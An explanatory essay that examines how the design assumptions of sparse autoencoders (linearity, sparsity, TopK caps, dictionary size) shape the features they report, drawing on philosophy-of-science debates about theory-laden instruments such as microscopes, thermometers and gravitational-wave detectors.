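# The assumptions built into sparse autoencoders and the theory-ladenness of instruments

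## Sparse autoencoders and theory-laden observation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. The parts it aims to find are called features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". An SAE produces candidate features without anyone specifying which ones to look for, which appeals to researchers who want to know what a model represents, including things nobody thought to test for. The literature is already large. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies on language processing alone.

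*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a large public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), compares them to a microscope. Philosophers of science have long asked how far a reading from a microscope or other instrument depends on the theory built into the device, and the same question applies to SAEs.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. A language model's input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes an activation for every token at every layer. A list of n numbers marks a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers treat an activation as a vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron.

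Interpreting activations one neuron at a time works occasionally, but more often a neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, the researchers found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

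Perhaps, then, the right unit is a direction in the activation space, which may involve many neurons, rather than a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and features that occur together add. A feature with direction W₁ at strength a, together with one with direction W₂ at strength b, gives the activation aW₁ + bW₂. The standard example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features in this way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into two core claims, that combining concepts means adding their vectors and that the intensity of a concept is the length of its vector. They also distinguish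 a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. Neither version implies that the features themselves are simple functions of the input. A network may detect sarcasm through a very complicated computation and still represent the result as a direction.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is a proposed solution in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely active together and the interference does little harm.

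Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial data with five features of differing importance, had the network compress the five numbers into two and then recover them, and varied how often each feature was zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it also stored the extra ones, at overlapping angles. A purely linear version of the network, which lacked the final step that filters out small values, never stored the extra features. However, the researchers had built the sparsity into the data, and they said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

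Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but there are others. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the four, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron ends up responding to more than one feature.

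### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses are true, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and the task is to recover that set. This problem is called dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately, using little compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) states that its approach rests on the two hypotheses. Bricken and colleagues counted the method's weakness as an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read.

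The basic SAE has two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a unit with its own rule for switching on (a row of W_enc and its offset) and its own direction (a column of W_dec). The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind DeepMind's release, reserves "feature" for whatever the language model is thought to represent. In this usage,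 a latent is a candidate for a feature and may turn out not to be one.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Because every active latent adds to the loss, the encoder learns to leave most of them at zero. Designers also have to control the length of the directions. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every direction to match. Neither term depends on what the language model goes on to do with the activation.

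In a small example, a sparse autoencoder with three latents encodes the two-dimensional activation x = (3, 4). Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and its decoder offset is zero. Its encoder has learned the weights (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with offsets 0, 0 and −2. Before ReLU, the three latents are 3 − 4 = −1, −6 + 4 = −2 and 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), reconstructing x exactly from one latent.

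The code z = (3, 4, 0) would have rebuilt the activation equally well, since the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). Both codes have zero squared error, so their losses differ only in the penalty. At λ = 0.1 the first code has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0.7, so training pushes towards the first.

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. Lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.95 raises the squared error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The loss is now smaller, but the reading is slightly wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes the squared error alone. With k = 1 in the example, the encoder keeps the 5 and discards the −1 and the −2.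 The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to get a suitable number.

That number, averaged over inputs, is called L0. In the example it is 1 for the first code and 2 for the second. Before training, the researcher chooses both L0 and the dictionary size, which is the number of latents in the SAE. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For some layers, McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, with L0 targets of 10, 50 or 150. They reach these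 targets with another SAE variant, JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold below which it stays at zero. All these SAEs reconstruct the activation they receive, while a related model, the transcoder, predicts a component's output from its input.

Training does not label the latents. To label one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, now often using a language model. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest examples nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires more weakly for similar bridges and other monuments. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand activating passages for each of four latents fitted the proposed label. Passages with strong activations fitted well, and those with weak activations fitted less well. However, they had picked these four latents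 because they were easy to interpret, and the grading tested only whether the concept is present when the latent fires. A label also implies that the latent fires whenever the concept is present, which proved harder to measure.

A label that is plainly too broad can also get a high automatic score. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" scored highly because the scoring method gave most weight to covering the cases where the latent fires and little to the cases where it doesn't. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a latent's description as a hypothesis to be tested on fresh examples and near misses.

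### Theory-ladenness

An observation or measurement is theory-laden when it depends on theory that the observer assumes or that is built into the instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates the idea with a thermometer. Someone who takes a reading as evidence of a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers of that sort behave in those conditions. If those claims are false, the reading does not support the conclusion, whether or not the user has thought about them.

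Philosophers have found that theory can affect observation in several ways, and their oldest worry is about perception. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops by strobe light, and he drew what he saw as neat, symmetrical stars. When he switched to photography in 1894, he got irregular splats. He then went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded lopsided splashes all along but had set them aside as accidents. Theory can also affect what words mean. Two physicists may both report a "temperature" but mean different things by it if one thinks of heat as a fluid and the other as the motion of molecules. The word "feature" has some of the same ambiguity, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of it without committing to any.

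Instruments depend on theory both in their design and in the steps that turn their signal into a result. A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column, which we convert to a temperature by assuming that mercury expands as it warms. Using the thermometer to test whether things expand when heated therefore looks circular, although an independent check on the thermometer can remove the circularity. Brain imaging requires a much longer chain of inference. Elaborate algorithms turn radio signals into the coloured patches on a functional MRI scan, relying on assumptions about how blood oxygen follows the firing of neurons. An SAE is more like the scanner than the thermometer in how much processing and theory lie between its signal and its result.

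This instrumental kind of theory-ladenness matters most for SAEs, because the loss, the dictionary size and the L0 shape the latents before anyone labels them. The person labelling them may well then see the pattern they expect, or use "feature" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome that someone infers from it using a model of how the instrument works. For example, "Latent 3 reads 5" is an indication, from which someone might infer the outcome "The network is representing such-and-such". That outcome could turn out to be an artefact, produced by the instrument or procedure and not by the thing under study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, across the field, what researchers observe in a network depends partly on the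 operations and assumptions they use to observe it, so those choices are part of the evidence.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description. They stayed agnostic, but similar features recur in different models, which they took as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

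In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first direction stands for French text, the second for cooking, and the third for French cooking. Given the activation (3, 4), the SAE with three latents reports a single feature, French cooking. If the third latent is removed and the SAE is retrained, it would naturally report two features, French and cooking. The language model is the same in both cases. It produces the point (3, 4) and, over billions of inputs, the pattern in which such points fall, which limits the dictionaries that can reconstruct them well. The researcher chooses the number of latents, the penalty, and the rule that an activation is a sum of directions. A reported feature therefore depends on both the network and the method, which raises the question of what each contributes.

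## How philosophers of science judge instruments that embody a theory

Long before SAEs existed, scientists had to work out how much of a reading came from the object and how much from the instrument. They sometimes succeeded, and philosophers have studied how they did it.

### Duhem on reading an instrument

The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard told experimenters to set aside their theories in the laboratory and record the facts as they found them. The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, replied that a physicist cannot do this, because nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret its reading without theory. On his account, a physicist works with two instruments at once, the physical one on the bench and an idealised version of it to reason about.

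A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. Newton held that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought such a result would refute the projectile theory. Duhem thought it refuted only the whole group of assumptions, which included claims about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles. A determined physicist could have kept the projectiles and changed another assumption. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. A researcher whose SAE reconstructs activations badly has the same problem as the doctor, because the fault may lie in the idea that features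 are directions, in the dictionary size or in the training.

Duhem's argument shows that we rely on theory when we read an instrument, but not that the theory determines the reading. Franklin (2015), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment*, points to the measurements of radiation from hot bodies that led Max Planck to introduce the quantum. The experimenters described their work in the language of classical physics, but their results contradicted classical physics.

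### Hacking's microscopes

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking argued that philosophers had exaggerated the role of theory. He said people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. Biologists misunderstood how their microscopes worked until 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained that the image depends on diffraction, the bending of light by fine detail. Yet much of what they had seen was really there. Later, physicists who used the field emission microscope to picture large molecules first thought the pictures were a kind of shadow, then decided they were diffraction patterns, but they kept trusting the same pictures. *Instruments in Scientific Practice* similarly argues that a measuring device still gives the same reading after a change of theory, although scientists may understand the reading differently.

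Hacking did not think microscopes had always deserved this trust. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, banned them from his laboratory. Hacking considered the ban sensible because the lenses of the time mostly produced artefacts. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artefacts, were part of living matter.

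Hacking's answer relies partly on agreement between instruments that work differently. Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots called dense bodies. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer suspected that the microscope was producing them. Researchers fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then prepared the same slices for a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that a stain re-emits, and photographed the same squares again. The dots appeared in the same places, which convinced Skaer that he had been wrong. The two processes share almost no physics, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. He added that this agreement is not conclusive and does not show what the dense bodies are.

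The grids gave him a second argument. Manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope show the same letters on the finished disc. Since people put those letters there, we know that these microscopes show small structures correctly. The argument is slightly circular, because people also use microscopes to check the discs, but any of a dozen unrelated kinds will do for the check. A more important limit is that success with a metal grid shows only that a microscope can resolve letters of that size. A cell is mostly transparent and may need a poisonous stain before anything is visible, so a microscopist whose instrument passes the grid test can still misread a cell.

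Hacking's other ground for trust was intervention, which he discusses under the heading "Don't just peer: interfere." A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell can watch the needle go through the wall and the fluid come out where it should.

His tests may well apply to SAEs, but his relaxed attitude to theory does not. He could say that the physics in a microscope is independent of the cells under it, because the theory of lenses includes no claims about what platelets contain. The design of an SAE, however, assumes that the features of the network under study are directions and that few are active at once. These assumptions affect the SAE's readings as well as their interpretation. Physicists could reverse their theory of the field emission microscope and keep the old pictures, whereas a researcher who changes an SAE's penalty and retrains it gets different numbers.

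### When built-in theory does harm

Franklin distinguishes the theory of the apparatus from the theory of the phenomenon under study. If the two are distinct, the instrument's dependence on theory does no harm. Peter Kosso defended a similar condition in *Observability and Observation in Physical Science* (1989), where he argued that an observation's objectivity depends on whether the theories behind it are independent of the theory it tests. Testing thermal expansion with a mercury thermometer is circular because the thermometer itself relies on expansion. Franklin proposes calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer.

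The theory behind an instrument need not be completely separate from the theory it is used to test. Chalmers (2003), in *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*, examined an early use of the electron microscope to observe dislocations, which are faults in the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal. He argues that although the researchers relied on the theory of the microscope, they had a strong case for the results, the theory of dislocations and the theory of the microscope at once. If he is right, some overlap is tolerable as long as the shared assumption can be checked against something outside it.

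A theory built into an instrument can also do harm by ruling out contrary results in advance. Franklin's example is a neutrino experiment in the early 1970s at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. When a neutrino hits a target, it may turn into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, or it may remain a neutrino. The second outcome comes from a process called a neutral current, which physicists at the time assumed, as a rule of thumb, did not exist. The team therefore designed the detector's trigger to record an event only if a muon came out, which would have made the detector miss every neutral current. Theorists then pointed out that a new theory predicted neutral currents. The team changed the trigger before running the experiment, which became one of those that discovered neutral currents. Earlier experimenters had recorded such events but attributed them to stray neutrons.

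Theory can mislead researchers even when their apparatus works. In 1928 Richard Cox and his colleagues scattered electrons twice and found a difference between left and right that nobody had predicted. Soon afterwards Nevill Mott predicted a difference between forward and backward scattering. Physicists spent the 1930s looking for Mott's effect, and nobody outside Cox's group tried to reproduce Cox's result. In retrospect, that result was evidence that some physical processes differ from their mirror images, which physicists established only in 1957. Researchers who study only the latents they can interpret risk overlooking evidence in a similar way.

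Whether an SAE's assumptions do harm therefore depends on the question. A researcher might want to know whether a language model distinguishes French from other languages. The SAE's design assumes nothing about French, and the researcher can check a latent against texts whose language is already known. If the question is whether the model represents concepts as directions, the SAE is like the first Fermilab detector. Every latent has a direction by construction, so an SAE can return only features that are directions. Evidence against the assumption could appear only indirectly, for example as activations the SAE reconstructs badly or latents that make no sense.

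### Regnault's thermometers

Independence is easy to recommend when a second, trusted instrument exists, but early researchers on heat had none. Hasok Chang tells their story in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, include much of the original data.

The researchers could not observe temperature, so they inferred it from something they could observe, such as the height of a liquid. This requires a law connecting the two, but to test the law they would have needed to know the temperature already. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It had practical consequences, because thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one read 26°C.

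In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water would give a mixture exactly halfway between the two temperatures, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat put the true temperature of the mixture above De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy's put it below. To choose between these figures, De Luc would have needed a thermometer he already trusted.

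In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. If a type of thermometer is to give true temperatures, he reasoned, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. This is the criterion of comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it when their makers used different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
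| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury columns differ by 6.5°C in the last row, which is a failure whether or not the air thermometer in the first column is right. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one holding air at about three-quarters of the other's pressure. Up to 340°C, they never differed by more than 0.3°C.

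Chang admires Regnault's test because it needed hardly any theory of heat. It assumed only that a real physical property has one value in a given situation, and Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air and the test was whether the final readings agreed.

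Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault showed air thermometers to be consistent, not correct. He was also lucky that the other gas he tried, whose readings drifted almost 3°C from the air thermometer's, was less consistent with itself than air was. Otherwise, two types of thermometer would have passed his test and contradicted each other. This test of self-consistency, called comparability, can eliminate a bad instrument, but more than one type might pass it, or none could.

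The same demand makes sense for SAEs, since two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same network, should find much the same latents. The assumption of a single value is less secure for networks than for temperature, because a network might have more than one correct description, just as an animal can be both a spaniel and a dog.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins turned De Luc's problem into a general challenge, which he called the experimenters' regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains, scientists trust data because a reliable instrument produced them, but they judge the instrument reliable because it produces the right data.

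Collins's best-known case is the early search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detector, a large metal bar, was picking up waves much stronger than anyone expected. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Whether a good detector should register anything depended on whether waves that strong existed, so it seemed that nobody could identify the good detectors without first settling that question. Collins concluded that facts alone cannot close such a controversy, because scientists have no formal way to test an apparatus independently of its results.

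Franklin replies that they often do have one, which is calibration. The experimenter feeds the instrument a substitute signal of known strength and sees whether it responds. Weber's critics sent pulses of energy into their detectors and recovered the pulses. Weber objected that real gravity waves might have a different shape, which his method of analysis would catch and theirs would miss. The critics then applied his method to their data and still found nothing. They could do all this without knowing beforehand whether the waves existed.

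That answers the regress as a general argument, but Weber's objection was reasonable, because a calibration is only as good as the resemblance between the substitute and the real signal, and people can disagree about that resemblance. Franklin's *Experiment in Physics* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists calibration among several strategies for validating a result, and adds that no single strategy or fixed combination of them guarantees a correct result.

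### The mesosome

For more than twenty years from about 1960, microbiologists believed that bacteria contain a small membrane-bound structure they called the mesosome, which they could see only with an electron microscope. Because the microscope needs a vacuum, they first had to fix the cells with chemicals, mostly osmium tetroxide, and use others to protect them from freezing water. Some then embedded the cells in resin and cut thin slices, while others froze the cells quickly and fractured them along their membranes. At first researchers found mesosomes under a variety of conditions, but more and more of them later failed to, and by the mid-1980s the field had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts of the preparation.

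The mesosome case seems to count against Hacking's argument from agreement, which philosophers now discuss under the name of robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness failed as a test in this case, because microscopists had seen mesosomes in specimens prepared in several ways even though mesosomes were not real. He also found an instance of Collins's regress, since researchers were judging experiments by their results. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that a fuller reading of the research shows that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to follow it.

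Culp's defence requires a way to tell which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has supplied one. Hudson (1999) argues in *Mesosomes* that microbiologists asked whether the process that produced the pictures was reliable, rather than counting methods. Experiments showed that the process was unreliable, because the fixing chemicals damaged membranes and so produced the mesosomes. The philosopher Marcel Weber regards this as an ordinary demonstration that the chemicals caused the mesosomes.

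Hudson and Marcel Weber seem to have the stronger argument. When some pictures contain mesosomes and others do not, counting the pictures cannot settle whether mesosomes are real, but a microbiologist with evidence that the fixative produces them knows which pictures to discount. Their account also allows for the dense bodies, where agreement did settle the question. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common that could have produced the same dots, whereas two ways of cutting a cell cannot rule out damage from a chemical applied before both. Agreement among many SAEs may be more like agreement among the slices of bacteria, because the SAEs differ in dictionary size or in the rule for switching latents on, but all are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

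### The theory-free ideal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explicitly apply theory-ladenness to SAEs. They argue against the hope that, given enough data, researchers could understand a network entirely in its own terms, free of all human bias. They call this hope the theory-free ideal, a term from Mel Andrews, who does not hold the ideal either. SAEs encourage the hope because researchers do not specify which features an SAE should find.

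Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue partly from the general claim, made by Duhem and later philosophers, that all observation is theory-laden. They also cite a machine learning result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that no method can separate the underlying factors in a set of data, in the general case, without some assumption about the data's structure. Anyone who uses an SAE therefore makes assumptions, starting with sparsity and linearity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a researcher who chooses the TopK or JumpReLU design, both of which set small values to zero, also makes the less obvious assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

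They conclude, convincingly, that interpretability cannot be pure engineering, and that researchers who think they have no theoretical commitments can easily end up with wrong ones. However, they use "theory-laden" to mean both that a good explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and that an SAE relies on claims about how networks store information. Unfamiliar concepts may make an explanation useless to a reader without making it false, but the claims about networks can themselves be false. They also give two reasons for adopting an assumption, that it is a good guess about the data or that it makes the results easier to understand, but only the first is a reason to think that the latents describe the network.

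Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument does not show that any particular feature is an artefact, and they do not claim that it does. If all observation is theory-laden, then so were the observations of dense bodies, which were real, and of mesosomes, which were not, so theory-ladenness cannot be what distinguishes them. For the same reason, pointing out that every instrument is theory-laden does not defend an SAE against evidence of an artefact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation by whether its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, and a theory-laden explanation can pass or fail that test. Rothbart and Slayden (1994), in *The Epistemology of a Spectrometer*, likewise deny that instruments must fail because their data are theory-laden.

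How much the theory influences the result also matters. Brewer and Lambert reviewed evidence from psychology and the history of science and found that theory strongly affects perception only when what people see is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. Something similar probably holds for SAEs. The designer's preferences have little effect when the activations allow only one good reconstruction, but if several are equally good, as with the point (3, 4) that one latent or two could rebuild, the penalty determines which one the SAE learns.

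### Five checks

These cases suggest five ways to find out whether a reported feature comes from the network or from the method. The simplest is to change a setting that shouldn't matter, as Regnault did with the glass. If the feature still appears, it does not depend on that setting, at least over the range tested, though it may depend on an assumption that every version shares. If it disappears, the setting contributed something, but the feature is not necessarily false. Regnault could treat disagreement as failure because a body has only one temperature, whereas two dictionaries of different sizes might both be right, like two maps at different scales.

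Researchers can use a known sample, such as Hacking's grid or the pulses in the gravity wave detectors, to test whether an instrument can find what is there. The encyclopedia's physics entry gives an example from infrared spectroscopy, where chemists could not always obtain a pure substance and had to dissolve it. They knew which lines the solvent would add, and seeing those lines gave them confidence in the rest of the spectrum. For SAEs, researchers can build artificial data from features they have chosen. If the SAE recovers those features, the method works on data of that kind. When the data were built from sparse directions, this success shows little about whether real networks are also built that way. Failure on such data is more informative, because the data suit the method as well as any could.

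A null test applies the instrument to a blank, a specimen that lacks the thing of interest, as when a chemist measures the solvent alone. If the instrument finds nothing comparable in the blank, its usual readings depend on something that the blank lacks. If it finds much the same as before, those readings are not good evidence by themselves, although the thing may still be present in the real specimen. How to interpret either result depends on what the blank leaves out. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, but the text that passes through it still has all its structure.

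Agreement between two instruments is stronger evidence the less they share. The encyclopedia's biology entry distinguishes independence in the physical process from independence in the theoretical assumptions behind the analysis. For SAEs the assumptions matter more. A method that does not assume sparse directions would be a much better check on an SAE than a second SAE with a different rule for switching latents on, which is hardly independent of the first. If a method without that assumption finds the same feature, the feature is unlikely to be an artefact shared by both. If it does not, either method may be wrong, or the two may be sensitive to different things, since even the dense bodies do not show up under every technique.

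Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over biologists when they intervene, because they can change any number in an activation exactly and run the rest of the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt two criteria that rely on this. If a network represents a property, removing the information about it should make the network worse at tasks that need it, and inserting the information should make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. If an intervention has the predicted effect, later layers respond to the change. If it doesn't, the latent's direction may play no part in the computation, or the change may just have produced an activation unlike any the network normally computes.

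Even a successful intervention can fail to show whether a network has one feature or two. In the earlier example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for French cooking, (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for cooking. Adding five units of French cooking to an activation changes it by (3, 4). Adding three units of French and four of cooking makes the same change, so the network must respond in the same way to both.

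## What the design of a sparse autoencoder assumes

The two hypotheses behind SAEs are visible in their equations. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) points out that the decoder formula x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec expresses the linear representation hypothesis, and that making z longer than x builds in superposition. The rest of the design adds assumptions that neither hypothesis includes, such as how many latents can be active and whether their values can be negative. When one of these assumptions is false, the SAE still returns a list of latents, sometimes with no sign of the problem.

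### Activations are sums of fixed directions

The decoder can only multiply fixed directions by numbers and add the results. This design assumes that networks store information in the same way, which is a reasonable guess because the next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums of an activation's entries, and so can read the strength of a direction in one step. But features can be readable in this way without adding up to the activation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* separates three claims that researchers tend to treat as one: that a feature's value is a single number, that projecting the activation onto the feature's direction approximately recovers that number, and that the activation is the sum of all the feature directions multiplied by their values. The decoder depends on the third claim, which does not follow from the first two.

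The French cooking example shows why. Projecting the activation (3, 4) onto the directions for French, cooking and French cooking gives 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Suppose that later parts of the network use all three numbers, one to choose French words, another to choose cooking terms and another to recall facts about French cuisine. All three would then be features represented as directions. But multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results gives 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which is twice the activation. To rebuild (3, 4), the SAE has to leave out French cooking, leave out the other two, or shrink the values, for example to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which are not the numbers the network uses. All these codes have zero reconstruction error, so measuring that error would not reveal the missing features or changed values.

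A network might also store some information in a form other than a direction, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. The SAE would need several directions to cover the circle, and the reconstruction error would rise if they covered it badly. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstructions had clearly lost something, but such a loss has several possible causes, and a researcher, like Duhem's doctor, has only one symptom to go on.

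### Few features are active at once

Superposition works only if most features are absent most of the time, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to look for sparse codes. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows what the penalty assumes by treating SAE training as a probability problem. Suppose that reconstruction errors are bell-shaped random noise, and that before seeing any activation we think the probability of a code z is proportional to exp(−λ Σ zᵢ). Then the code with the lowest loss is the most probable one given the activation. In the French cooking example, with λ = 0.1, this prior makes (0, 0, 5) about 1.2 times (e^0.2) as probable as (3, 4, 0).

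The penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that the features active on one token are independent of those active on the next, and that the typical number of active features is the same throughout the text. Lubana and colleagues found that real activations fit neither assumption. In the two language models they studied, the number of dimensions in which activations vary grew steadily through a text, and the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

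Images raise the same problem. A vision model cuts an image into small squares called patches and computes an activation for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patch activations would not change the latents or the loss an SAE gives each one. Training therefore does not favour a latent that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered bits of it. They built an SAE that assumes neighbouring patches mostly share features, with a separate allowance for local detail. On artificial data with known features, it recovered those features better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. This data suited their SAE because they had generated it from smooth regions plus local detail, but the SAE's latents also matched labelled objects better on activations from a real vision model, DINOv2.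 However, their SAE reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

The independence assumption is a preference that good evidence can outweigh, so an ordinary SAE can still learn a latent that stays on for a whole paragraph. A cap on the number of active latents is stricter. A TopK encoder with k = 50 uses almost exactly 50 latents on every token, whether the token is a comma or the last word of a complicated argument. If the network has 200 features active, the encoder must drop some or use latents that merge several. If it has three, the encoder fills the remaining places with other latents. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the cap is no higher than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some nearly identical activations. A quantity that changes smoothly inside the network can then look like several separate features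 switching on and off.

Lee and colleagues object that nobody has a principled reason for choosing any particular k. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant, BatchTopK, that sets the cap for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. The researcher still has to choose the average number of active latents per input (the L0), and a wrong choice can make many latents inaccurate. In an artificial test with an average of 11 active features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected.

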